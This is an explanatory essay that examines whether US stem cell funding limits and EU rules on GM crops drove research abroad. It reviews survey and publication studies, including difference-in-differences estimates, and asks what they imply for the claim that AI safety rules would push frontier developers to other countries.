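# Did restrictive biotechnology rules drive research abroad, and would AI safety rules do the same?

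## What does it mean for research to relocate because of a rule?

Relocation is the move of people, laboratories or company research from one jurisdiction to another. It differs from a change of legal address, which a company can make without moving any research. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a common prediction is that if a country makes AI developers prove their systems are safe before they may go ahead, the developers will leave for countries that require no proof. People who predict this often add that it has already happened in biotechnology, where they say scientists and companies went elsewhere after meeting strict rules in the United States and Europe. Most of that history comes from two episodes.

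On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush's administration limited US federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells come from early human embryos, can renew themselves and can develop into almost any cell type. The funding limits lasted until 9 March 2009, according to *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States* (2015).

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF decided to move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. The business worked on genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. These crops need authorisation in the European Union.

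Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have warned that it could drive work abroad. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for safety standards and perhaps licences, but lists "regulatory flight" as an open problem because rules could backfire if they led companies to move to less demanding jurisdictions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, adds that a country with a fairly small market may be more exposed. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to countries outside the pause. Companies have also issued warnings, including a remark by OpenAI's chief executive in May 2023 about leaving the European Union.

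Opponents of the claim give reasons that are not very consistent with each other. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that firms and investors mostly would not leave, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and investment flows towards regulated markets. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the companies may badly want to leave, but the US government could stop them. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses biotechnology as evidence against the claim, arguing that countries that disregard international norms do not usually attract innovation. Russia and China relaxed some of their vaccine rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before the West did, but those vaccines worked less well. This is only one example, and the countries differed in more than their vaccine rules.

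Some terms need to be defined before the question can be tested. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the category changes as the technology does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) quotes one definition of frontier models, which covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Anderljung and colleagues define them by their potential for severe harm to public safety, although some of the group would have preferred a definition by capability.

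Under an affirmative safety regime, a developer must show that a system is acceptably safe before proceeding, and the regulator does not have to show that it is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from older industries. A US nuclear reactor design, for example, must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests as an illustration that a developer might have to keep the risk of certain AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can yet calculate that risk with any confidence. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety, but says that AI experts do not know how to give it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that watertight safety cases for very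 advanced models may be impossible before the models are trained. If that is right, a strict version of the requirement would act as a temporary ban, and the relocation claim deserves more attention than it would for a rule that companies could satisfy by spending money.

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a place to operate because its rules are lighter. Such a place may be harder to find than it seems. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and that the Chinese company Baidu waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment before it could release its chatbot. Governments could prevent regulatory arbitrage by agreeing on common rules, but Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects their differing interests to make agreement difficult.

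### Three kinds of rule

What anyone gains by moving depends on the kind of rule they want to get away from.

A funding condition limits what public money may pay for but leaves the activity legal. The 2001 funding limits worked this way. A scientist under such a condition needs another source of money for the restricted work, which may be found at home or abroad.

A conduct rule bans an activity, or requires a licence for it, within a particular area. A city ban on garden bonfires, for example, applies only inside the city limits. People who can move out of the area can avoid such a rule entirely.

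A market-access rule applies to whatever people sell or use in a territory, wherever it was developed. For example, a baby's cot sold in a country must meet that country's safety standard, so a manufacturer that moves its factory abroad must still meet the standard or give up those customers. Anderljung and colleagues suggest this design as a remedy for regulatory flight. They reason that people seldom change country to use a different AI model, and that companies want to serve people where they live.

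Real regimes mix these kinds of rule. In the European Union, a company needs consent to sell a GM crop, which is a market-access rule, and to plant one in a field trial, which is a conduct rule. Lawmakers could similarly apply affirmative safety, which is a standard of proof, at more than one point. Anderljung and colleagues describe a licence for wide deployment, like drug approval, and a licence for development, like the certificates that experimental aircraft need. The deployment licence would be a market-access rule, while the development licence would be a conduct rule, as would the computing threshold in *Taking control*. Conduct rules give a developer the clearest legal reason to train its models elsewhere. Neither biotechnology episode is a pure case of a conduct rule, so even a clear finding about stem cells or GM crops would not apply to AI without further argument.

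### Five outcomes that people call flight

In European Newsroom (2025), Richard Zaltzman, the head of the food innovation body EIT Food, says that some European start-ups go abroad because they cannot get gene-edited products to market in Europe. Paarlberg, in *Europe Is Sinking Biotech—Again*, complains that European caution has slowed agricultural biotechnology for more than two decades. Both men blame strict rules, but Zaltzman is talking about companies that moved and Paarlberg about work that happened late or never happened, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other. At least five different outcomes are called flight, and each leaves different evidence.

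Research may relocate when scientists leave posts in one country for posts in another. Records of named scientists' employers and addresses before and after the rule would show such moves. Forecasts and intentions would not, and neither of the following reports counts actual departures. Brickley's *Scientists Seek Passports to Freer Environments*, written while the Bush administration was still undecided, quoted Harry Griffin of the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, who was sure that a "reverse brain drain" to Europe was coming. More recently, Scientific American reported a poll by the journal *Nature* in which three quarters of US respondents were thinking of moving abroad.

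A company may move its laboratories. The evidence for this is in its sites and staff numbers: which posts it closed, which it opened, and whether the same projects continued at the new address. AI companies are harder to assess because they can also move their computing without moving the company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes developers that relocate their businesses from those that keep their staff and offices in place and move only their workloads to data centres under lighter rules. According to Redwood Research, a company seeking full independence from the US government would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property out of the country.

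Research can shift abroad without anyone moving. A firm may keep its old laboratory and build the next one in another country, or foreign competitors may expand to fill the gap. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raises this possibility for AI, since a US moratorium would have no force internationally and companies in other countries would go on investing. *AI pause will likely backfire* notes that, with remote work, a researcher could also join a laboratory headquartered abroad without leaving home. Detecting this kind of shift requires tracking where new projects, laboratories and papers appear each year. A country's share of the total can fall even while its output grows. If it goes from 50 of the world's 100 papers to 60 of 150, its share falls from 50 to 40 per cent, although it publishes a fifth more papers.

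Researchers can also respond by substitution, which means continuing the restricted work without moving, through other funding, foreign partners or another method. Funding acknowledgements and co-authors' addresses would reveal it. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) concluded in *Growing Stem Cells* that scientists respond strategically to funding restrictions, including by collaborating with partners abroad. An opinion article in The Scientist, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argues that the 2001 limits increased total funding for stem cell research because they prompted state governments, industry and charities to contribute. In the statistics, a paper with a foreign co-author can look like evidence of relocation even when the American researchers have not moved.

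The work may also stop. Abandonment is the hardest outcome to see, because a project that nobody started leaves no record. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego gave a partial example in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Work on human embryonic cells outside the federal limits required private money and a separate laboratory with new staff and equipment, and Gage said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." A list of scientists who moved abroad would not include him. A researcher looking for abandonment would check whether scientists like Gage began to publish on other subjects, and whether worldwide output in the field fell below what would have been expected without the rule.

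Supporters of affirmative safety will say that a safety rule worked if a developer drops a dangerous project because it cannot show that the project is safe, but the rule has failed on their own terms if the same project continues abroad with fewer precautions.

### Why a count of departures proves little

Suppose thirty stem cell scientists left a country in the year after a restriction took effect. Scientists often change countries for money, a spouse's job or a better-equipped laboratory. Without knowing how many would have left anyway, we cannot tell whether thirty is a lot, or even whether the rule kept anyone from coming back.

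Aaron Levine, then a doctoral candidate at Princeton, faced this problem in the stem cell debate. "We've heard a lot of anecdotes about people leaving the country," he said in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*. He ran a survey instead and, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), compared the job offers received by stem cell scientists with those received by biomedical scientists in less contentious fields. The second group serves as a comparison group because its members experienced the same years and the same job market but were not subject to the rule.

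A comparison group is not enough on its own, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Stem cell scientists, for example, may always have been more mobile. The standard way to deal with this is difference-in-differences. The researcher measures both groups before and after the rule, then subtracts the comparison group's change from the restricted group's change. The four numbers below are invented to illustrate the method, and give departures from the country per 100 scientists.

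| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Comparison field | 3 | 6 | +3 |

Departures from the restricted field rose from four to nine scientists per hundred after the rule. Departures from the comparison field also rose, from three to six, although no new rule applied there, so something else was drawing scientists abroad. The rule's estimated effect is therefore (9 − 4) − (6 − 3) = 2 departures per hundred. On these figures, the restricted field would have lost seven scientists per hundred without the rule. Attributing all nine departures to the rule, or even the increase of five, would overstate its effect.

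That answer assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but human embryonic stem cell research was only a few years old in 2001, so there are few earlier years to check. The result can also change depending on whether researchers compare the groups in absolute or proportional terms. Departures from the comparison field doubled. If departures from the restricted field would also have doubled without the rule, they would have risen from 4 to 8 per hundred, and the rule accounts for one departure per hundred instead of two.

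Furman and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to the 2001 funding limits. California voters approved Proposition 71 in November 2004, committing about $3 billion of state money to stem cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* studies that commitment using synthetic control, a related method that builds an artificial comparison state from a weighted mixture of real ones. Neither method suits BASF's decision, because a single decision by one company gives no average to calculate, so the evidence has to come from the company's stated reasons, the timing, and what its competitors did under the same rules.

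Relocation can distort a comparison between a country with a rule and one without it. If a laboratory that publishes ten papers a year moves from the first country to the second, output falls by ten at home and rises by ten abroad. The difference between the two changes is twenty papers, although the home country lost only ten. Comparing two fields within one country avoids that error but can introduce a similar one, since a scientist who switches from embryonic to adult stem cells lowers output in one field and raises it in the other. A scientist who expects a restriction and leaves a year early is counted as leaving before the rule, which makes the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

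## Did stem cell scientists leave the United States after 2001?

Some stem cell scientists left the United States after 2001, but nobody has shown that many did. The best-known scientist to go, Roger Pedersen, announced his departure more than three weeks before the 2001 funding limits. Researchers who later used published papers to trace scientists' moves found a possible rise in departures in one year, 2003, and clearer signs of moves to California after that.

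### What the limits covered

Congress restricted federal money for embryo research before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. The Dickey Amendment, which Congress has attached to the budget of the Department of Health and Human Services every year since 1996, forbids spending that budget on creating human embryos for research or on research that destroys them. It applies to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most basic biomedical research at American universities. Deriving an embryonic stem cell line, a population of cells grown from one source that laboratories can keep and share, usually destroys an embryo. The Californian company Geron therefore paid for the work that first isolated the human cells in 1998, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

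The amendment did not settle whether the NIH could pay for experiments on cells that someone else had already taken from an embryo. The department's lawyers decided that it could, according to *On Embryo-Destructive Research* by Kheriaty, an opponent of such funding. In August 2000 the NIH issued guidelines on that basis. It would pay for research on stem cell lines, including new ones, as long as private money had paid for deriving them. It invited applications and scheduled a meeting to review them on 25 April 2001, but cancelled it days beforehand because the new Bush administration wanted to reconsider the guidelines.

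On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines derived before his speech, but not on later lines, whoever had paid to derive them. The decision released federal money for the first time, because the NIH had cancelled its first review and so had not funded any work under the 2000 guidelines. But scientists lost the federal support they could have received under those guidelines for research on later lines.

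The permitted lines were also fewer and worse than expected. Bush said more than sixty would qualify, but Levine counted only 21 on the approved list in October 2006. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A study of nine approved lines found serious abnormalities as the cells aged. The limits therefore became more burdensome over time, although their wording stayed the same.

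These limits applied only to research that used federal money. Scientists funded by a company, a charity or a state government could still derive new lines and experiment on them, and the federal government still funded adult stem cell research as usual. Scientists needed a separate laboratory to work on newer lines because they could not use premises or equipment that federal grants had paid for. In 2006 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was renovating space for research without federal money and planning a new building that would allow such work on campus (UCSF, 2006).

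Some later accounts describe the rule as harsher than it was. UCSF Magazine writes that any institution working on a newer line would lose all its federal funding, which seems to conflict with the university's own plans to do both kinds of research on one campus. *Chilly climate freezes talent* (Phillips, 2004) describes a ban on further public research into existing lines, the only lines the policy allowed. Readers who rely on these accounts will overestimate how strongly the rule pushed scientists to leave.

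Some states did impose conduct rules. Restrictions on embryo research in Louisiana and South Dakota prevented scientists from deriving new stem cell lines there. A broadly worded 1989 Pennsylvania law on fetal experiments may have made derivation a felony. Arkansas, Indiana and Iowa banned a cloning technique that scientists hoped to use to make cells matched to a patient. Scientists could avoid any of these laws by moving to another state, so the laws gave them a reason to leave their state but not the country.

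### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Pedersen, a professor of reproductive genetics at UCSF, announced on 16 July 2001 that he would move to Cambridge University in September. UCSF (2012) describes him as one of two US university scientists who pioneered work on human embryonic stem cells. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reports that he had to suspend privately funded work on campus that April and wanted to continue his research "with public support".

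Pedersen announced his move in July, so the August decision cannot have caused it. The case is still relevant, because the same political dispute lay behind both and scientists can leave in anticipation of a rule. But he left when the NIH was funding no research on these cells, so his move shows how one scientist reacted to the absence of NIH funding rather than to the partial funding that followed.

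He later described the move as a business decision. His laboratory depended on a California state programme, with Geron as the private sponsor, and BioWorld reported that he compared this to "being in a business with one customer". He said that he and his employees would have lost their careers more or less overnight if that funding had stopped.

Britain's Medical Research Council, which distributes public research money, recruited Pedersen with an accelerated grant. The grant came through a scheme that offered leading researchers from abroad up to £1 million without asking for a detailed proposal. Phillips quotes Pedersen as saying that he had to choose between "tremendous support" in Cambridge and "sitting on my hands" at home. His case does not show how much his problems in San Francisco and the British offer each contributed to his decision. A scientist with the same problems but no grant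 waiting in Cambridge might have stayed.

Not all of his research group went with him. According to UCSF Magazine, the university decided to move the team to a former dental laboratory in a shopping centre, and the team finished moving after Pedersen had chosen Cambridge. The magazine attributes the new premises to Bush's policy, although Phillips writes that restrictions had forced Pedersen off campus before he left. Pedersen relocated, but his former colleagues used substitution, continuing their work in a different building with money from other sources. Counting only famous scientists would therefore give the false impression that the United States had lost this research.

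Pedersen's career also shows that a move can outlast its cause by years. Cambridge kept his productive laboratory long after the US funding limits ended. His group there derived a new type of stem cell from mouse embryos, according to the Cambridge Stem Cell Institute. He returned to Stanford for a one-year sabbatical more than three years after the limits ended (Vaughan 2012), and in 2018 he took a post there as an adjunct professor and senior research scientist (*Roger A. Pedersen*).

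Vaughan writes that campaigners used his departure to argue for funding from outside the federal government. Their campaign ended in Proposition 71, so his departure helped persuade California to pay for the research. That money may then have kept other scientists from leaving.

### Looking for others who left

In July 2001 many people expected Pedersen to be the first of many scientists to leave. Infection Control Today reported that many other researchers were looking for jobs abroad. By then the Medical Research Council had brought another stem cell researcher to Britain, from Harvard to Oxford, and said several others had approached it. Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported that there had been "no stampede" a year after Pedersen's arrival.

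Attention then turned to Singapore, which in November 2003 opened Biopolis, a $287 million government-funded biotechnology centre with a focus on stem cells. Ronald Green, a bioethicist at Dartmouth College, told Phillips that American researchers were "talking about Singapore and other places". The article does not name an American stem cell scientist who had gone there. BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?* mentions scientists Singapore had attracted from the United Kingdom. British rules were already among the most permissive in the world, so those scientists probably moved for other reasons, such as money or facilities.

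Miodrag Stojkovic, who created Britain's first cloned human embryo at Newcastle University, also left the country for reasons unrelated to its rules. He moved to Valencia in 2006, partly because he felt that a colleague had taken too much credit for his team's work, according to a report in The Scientist that a reader quoted under an article in California Stem Cell Report. If he had left an American university that year, commentators would very likely have blamed Bush's stem cell policy.

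Personal ties also influence which countries scientists prefer. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies predicted which countries stem cell scientists preferred. But China appealed to American scientists across biomedical research, including fields outside the stem cell dispute, and its appeal was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora.

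Moves within the United States are easier to find. UCSF reported that Arnold Kriegstein left Columbia University in New York in 2004 to lead its stem cell programme, which then recruited four young scientists in a single year. According to Levine, leading scientists had reportedly already left Michigan, which restricted embryo research, for more permissive places by 2005. A move from New York to San Francisco does not reduce American research. Named cases provide little further evidence, because newspapers report on professors who leave and have no reason to report on the hundreds who stay.

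### What scientists said they might do

In September and October 2005 Levine sent his online survey to 1,033 stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes, and received 365 usable replies, a response rate of 35 per cent. In January 2006 he put similar questions to his comparison group, members of two biomedical societies, and received 1,029 usable replies, a response rate of 27 per cent.

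Levine published the results on job offers in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Stem cell scientists who ran their own laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received at least one job offer in the previous twelve months. They were 5.3 times as likely to have received an offer from abroad, and 7.5 times as likely to have received both foreign and domestic offers. Levine estimated that 12 per cent of the country's stem cell laboratory heads had both kinds of offer and were presumably considering leaving.

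These ratios are uncertain because they are based on few foreign offers. About 208 of the stem cell scientists who replied ran laboratories, and 12 per cent of them, or about 25 people, had foreign offers. With numbers this small, a handful of extra replies can change a ratio considerably. Levine warned, in a passage that BioEdge quotes, that he had "too few international offers" for firm conclusions.

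The two groups of scientists also differed in ways unrelated to Bush's policy. Among laboratory heads, 35 per cent in stem cell research were born outside the United States, against 20 per cent in the comparison fields. People who grew up abroad often keep professional contacts there and may hear about more foreign jobs. Stem cell research was also a fashionable new subject, and universities everywhere were hiring. Levine ran the survey only once, so there are no data from before 2001 for a difference-in-differences comparison. Stem cell scientists might already have been 5.3 times as likely to have a foreign offer in 2000.

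A scientist who receives a job offer may not accept it, and professors sometimes use outside offers to negotiate a better position where they already work. Levine's questions about future plans give slightly better evidence of whether scientists would move. He asked people to rate, from one to ten, how likely they were to leave their current institution within three to four years. Among stem cell laboratory heads, 34 per cent gave a score of six or more, compared with 21 per cent in other fields. But the question covered moves within the United States as well as abroad, so a professor planning to go from Michigan to Stanford would count towards the 34 per cent.

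The pattern was different among junior scientists. Most expected to move soon because doctoral and postdoctoral posts are temporary (73 per cent in stem cell research and 79 per cent in other fields). When asked where they would go if they moved, 21 per cent of the junior stem cell scientists chose another country, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Levine thought this probably reflected the larger number of foreign scientists in stem cell research. Many of those who chose another country had grown up and trained outside the United States, so some may have planned to go home.

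Levine surveyed scientists who were working in the United States in 2005, so he could not have reached anyone who had left between 2001 and then. If the most determined scientists had already gone, the survey would understate how many people the limits had driven out. Scientists who were unhappy with the policy may also have been more willing to respond, which would make the survey overstate that number.

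Levine's best evidence that policy mattered came from state laws. Using regression, a method for estimating the influence of several factors at once, he compared scientists in states that restricted the research with scientists elsewhere, allowing for age, tenure, and where they had been born and educated. Stem cell scientists who ran laboratories in restrictive states scored 1.1 points higher on his ten-point scale for likelihood of leaving. The difference was 1.2 points for those who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to. When he analyzed the groups separately, other biomedical scientists in the same states showed no clear difference, so poor salaries or weak local universities are less likely to explain the result. These states mostly imposed conduct rules, which their stem cell scientists could escape without leaving the country.

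Collaborators and tenure mattered more to scientists than state funding. Levine asked respondents which of eight factors would matter most in a decision to move. Laboratory heads most often chose the strength of the network of collaborators, at 37 per cent, while 15 per cent chose state funding for stem cell research. Junior scientists most often chose whether they could get tenure, at 35 per cent, and 11 per cent chose state funding.

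Yet the same people responded strongly to a specific offer of money. New Jersey was considering a plan to spend $150 million on stem cell facilities and $230 million on research grants. Scientists outside the state rated their interest in working there at 3.0 out of 10 if the plan failed and 6.9 if it passed. The plan included buildings as well as grants, and respondents had ranked good facilities highly, so the two answers do not flatly contradict each other, but they do show how much a stated preference depends on the question. Expressing interest on a web form also did not commit anyone to moving to New Jersey.

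In *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, Levine (2007) asked scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. Five states with supportive policies, including California and Massachusetts, made up 66 per cent of the choices of scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, compared with 32 per cent of the choices of biomedical scientists in other fields. A supportive policy raised a state's appeal to stem cell scientists by about ten percentage points or slightly more, relative to its appeal to the others.

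Restrictive laws had almost no measurable effect on these preferences, which seems to conflict with Levine's finding about plans to leave. One explanation is that his analysis of preferences covered only the 19 states that at least three stem cell scientists had listed, so it would have excluded the restrictive states that scientists disliked most.

### Where scientists actually went

Scientists normally list their employers on their papers, and a study published in 2021 used these addresses to trace moves between 1998 and 2008. The researchers took papers from MEDLINE, a large database of life science publications, and used existing data to identify which papers belonged to the same person. They then compared each scientist's addresses in the two years before a given year with those in the two years after it. Someone who published from Boston until 2002 and from Cambridge, England, afterwards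 would count as having moved abroad.

They sorted scientists into four groups, according to the words in the titles and abstracts of their papers:

- life scientists who had never mentioned stem cells in their papers or worked with anyone who had
- stem cell scientists who did not mention embryos
- scientists who mentioned stem cells and embryos, but not human embryos
- scientists who mentioned both stem cells and human embryos

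The 2001 limits applied directly to scientists who worked with human embryonic stem cells, so the other scientists in the study served as a comparison group. Only 2.7 per cent of the human embryonic stem cell scientists worked for companies. The study is therefore almost entirely about academics, who depended on public money far more than company scientists did.

Sorting people by keywords puts some of them in the wrong group. For example, a paper on adult stem cells that also mentioned human embryonic kidney cells, a common laboratory tool, would put its author in the restricted group. The timing of the labels matters more, because the researchers counted a scientist as a human embryonic stem cell researcher from three years before a relevant paper appeared. Someone who moved to Britain in 2002 to begin this work and published in 2004 would count as a member of the field who had left. Someone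 who stayed in the United States but gave up the subject before publishing on it would not appear in the group at all. Both features would tend to make departures look more common, but the study still found few.

Over the whole period, human embryonic stem cell scientists did not move unusually often. The records show a change of city in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for life scientists outside stem cell research. The comparison is rough because the stem cell scientists had been publishing for longer on average, and established scientists tend to move less. Even so, the figures don't show the restlessness that Levine's respondents expressed.

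To look for an effect of the 2001 limits, the researchers looked only at scientists who had moved to another city and estimated how likely they were to have gone abroad. This does not measure how many scientists left the country. If fewer scientists moved in a given year but the same number went abroad, the share going abroad would rise even though no more had left.

The researchers' main model included all four groups and used life scientists outside stem cell research as the baseline. A narrower version compared human embryonic stem cell scientists only with stem cell scientists who did not work on embryos. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. The odds of going abroad are the chance that a mover goes abroad divided by the chance that the mover does not. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same as in the baseline group.

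| Destination and year | Odds ratio, main model | Odds ratio, narrower model |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad, 2003 | 1.42 (not significant) | 1.48 (significant) |
| Abroad, 2004 | 1.06 (not significant) | 0.96 (not significant) |
| Abroad, 2006 | 0.77 (significant) | 0.79 (not significant) |
| California, 2005 | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.96 (significant) |
| California, 2006 | 1.85 (significant) | 2.17 (significant) |

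"Significant" here means that, if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The 2003 rise in moves abroad is significant in the narrower model but not in the main one. The estimated rise is very similar in both, so the models differ mainly in how certain the estimate is. The researchers concluded that they did not have conclusive evidence of increased departures after the 2001 limits.

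A single unusual year is weak evidence of a policy effect, which favours the more cautious reading. Each model tests ten separate years. If there were no real effect in any year and the years were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The narrower model also produces a significant result for 1999, before Bush was president, when human embryonic stem cell scientists were less likely to go abroad.

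The study could easily have missed a modest increase in departures, because human embryonic stem cell scientists were a small group and most scientists do not move in any given year. It is much stronger evidence against a large and lasting exodus than against a few dozen extra departures around 2003.

### What Proposition 71 changed

The clearest movement in the data is towards California. Among human embryonic stem cell scientists outside the state who moved to another city, about 5 per cent went to California in 2003. In 2006, two years after voters approved Proposition 71, about 12 per cent did. The share then fell back to around 7 per cent, which was normal for life scientists. Embryonic stem cell scientists already working in California also became less likely to leave.

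Levine's survey of job offers also supports this. In roughly the year after the vote, nearly 34 per cent of the offers that stem cell scientists reported came from California, compared with 11 per cent in other biomedical fields. The offers and the recorded moves agree here, which is not clearly true for foreign jobs.

The number of scientists moving to California had risen and largely fallen back before the state made its first research grants. Opponents of the measure had sued, which prevented the state from selling the bonds meant to pay for it. According to Levine, California awarded its first $12.1 million in April 2006 and, as of February 2007, expected to make its first research grants, of about $24 million, that month. Scientists seem to have responded to the promise of money, or to universities that were hiring because of it. Once those universities had filled their new posts, fewer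 scientists had a reason to come.

The MEDLINE researchers go further and argue that Proposition 71 averted an exodus. They point out that moves abroad rose when moves to California fell, and vice versa. Part of that pattern results from measuring each destination as a share of all movers, because when a larger share choose California, a smaller share is left for everywhere else, including foreign countries.

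The timing also makes Proposition 71 a doubtful explanation for the end of the rise. The share going abroad had already returned to normal in 2004, and California did not pass the measure until November of that year. The researchers had to infer the dates of moves from papers, and those dates can be off by a year or two, so the order of events is uncertain. But if the dates are roughly right, something other than Proposition 71 ended the rise, or the rise was partly due to chance. Proposition 71 may still have kept some scientists in the country later. In the main model, human embryonic stem cell scientists who moved in 2006 were less likely than other life scientists to go abroad.

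Between 2002 and 2008, 43 per cent of human embryonic stem cell scientists worked in states that had declared support for the research, compared with 32 per cent of life scientists outside the stem cell field. This does not prove that supportive laws attracted them, because states with large research universities already had more stem cell scientists, and those scientists and their universities had good reason to lobby for such laws. When human embryonic stem cell scientists moved, they were not clearly more likely than other life scientists to choose a supportive state.

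California could offer an alternative because the federal rule restricted only the use of federal money. If Congress had made it a crime to work on the excluded stem cell lines anywhere in the country, $3 billion from California would not have made the work legal, and scientists who wanted to continue would have had to go abroad. The modest number of departures after 2001 is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened under a national rule that restricted the research itself.

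### The new restriction in 2026

Federal rules for this research changed again on 23 January 2026, when the NIH stopped reviewing applications to add new embryonic stem cell lines to its approved list. It described this as a pause while it considers whether other methods could replace the cells, and took public comments until 24 April (NIH, 2026). Scientists can still use federal money for research on the 503 lines already on the list. The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that new restrictions would not save a single embryo, because federal money already cannot pay for deriving lines, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. In January the NIH also ended its support for research using human fetal tissue, which it treats as a separate policy.

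Like the 2001 limits, the pause withholds federal money from new lines and leaves other funding alone, but it gives scientists much less reason to move. They have 503 approved lines, compared with 21 in 2006. The NIH had not approved a line since December 2023, so few people were waiting for new ones. Many laboratories now use adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, a technique that did not exist in 2001. Nobody appears to have documented a scientist leaving the country because of the pause. The MEDLINE method needs about two years of papers after a move, so it could not detect departures in 2026 until around 2028.

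## Did embryonic stem cell research itself shrink or move abroad?

American research on human embryonic stem cells grew under the 2001 funding limits, but for two or three years it probably grew more slowly than it would have without the dispute over funding. It then mostly caught up. Much of the later growth came from wealthy universities and a few states that paid for the research, and many of the papers had foreign co-authors. Researchers still disagree about the size of the early slowdown, mainly because they counted different papers and compared them with different fields.

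### The first reports of a lag

For *An international gap in human ES cell research* (2006), Owen-Smith and McCormick searched a citation database for papers from November 1998 to December 2004. They found 1,392, but only 132 reported experiments that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. Among 108 of the papers from 2002 onwards, 53 came from foreign teams, 32 from American teams and 23 from international collaborations. Progress Educational Trust reported that the US share in Owen-Smith and McCormick's data fell from a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004.

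Owen-Smith and McCormick had no comparison field, so they could not tell whether the limits had caused the fall. Other countries were expanding their research in many subjects at the time, including RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off individual genes. Scientists first described RNAi in 1998, the same year human embryonic stem cells were isolated. Nobody restricted funding for it, yet the US share of RNAi papers fell from 47 per cent in 1998–2001 to 39 per cent in 2002–2005, according to Moon and Cho (2014) in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*.

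The 2006 data also showed little sign that American scientists were avoiding the field. In 2004, 50 institutions published their first paper using the cells, and 21 of them were American. On average, American papers appeared in more influential journals than foreign ones.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research Related to Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, examined papers up to 2006 that cited the first report of the cells' isolation. Americans led 36 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of papers citing the first RNAi report and 46 per cent of papers citing 50 other prominent biology articles from 1998. The gap is large, but Levine pooled all the years since 1998, so he could not show when it opened. If Americans had led only 36 per cent from the start, the limits did not reduce their share. He also suggested that some research may have moved into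 American companies, where scientists have less reason to publish. In that case, the work would have stayed in the country but produced fewer papers.

### Measuring the shortfall

Furman and colleagues tried to find out whether the gap opened after the policy. They began with a report on stem cells that the NIH published in June 2001, two months before Bush's speech. The report cited 17 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, 16 of which were in the citation database they used. They reasoned that anyone working with the cells would almost have to cite at least one of these papers, so they collected the later papers, up to 2007, that cited any of the 16. They assigned each to a country using its corresponding author's address.

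They did the same for 51 early papers on RNAi from a list by Ambion, a company that sold materials for RNAi research. American scientists had pioneered both fields. The fields use very different methods, so a stem cell scientist who lost funding was unlikely to switch to RNAi and distort the comparison.

Their method is difference-in-differences with an additional comparison between American and foreign papers. The quantity they estimated for each year is, in simplified form:

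relative US output = (US stem cell papers ÷ foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (US RNAi papers ÷ foreign RNAi papers)

Suppose that in one year there were 100 American RNAi papers for every 100 foreign ones, but only 40 American stem cell papers for every 100 foreign ones. Relative US output would be 0.40, or 60 per cent below what the RNAi pattern predicts. The full model also allows for the age of each early paper and for the fact that some papers attract far more citations than others. It gave these estimates:

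| Year | Relative US output |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.64 |
| 2000 | 0.89 |
| 2001 | 0.49 |
| 2002 | 0.42 |
| 2003 | 0.40 |
| 2004 | 0.67 |
| 2005 | 0.74 |
| 2006 | 0.66 |
| 2007 | 0.79 |

Furman and colleagues put the shortfall at 35 to 40 per cent, concentrated in 2001 to 2003. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish American output from the RNAi pattern. The low figure for 1999, before Bush became president, is a reason for caution. It is only weakly significant, but it suggests that the ratio could change considerably without any new policy.

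The August decision also cannot explain most of the drop in 2001. The researchers estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so few papers published that year could have reflected the decision. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the presidential election, when the NIH put its first grants for this work on hold.

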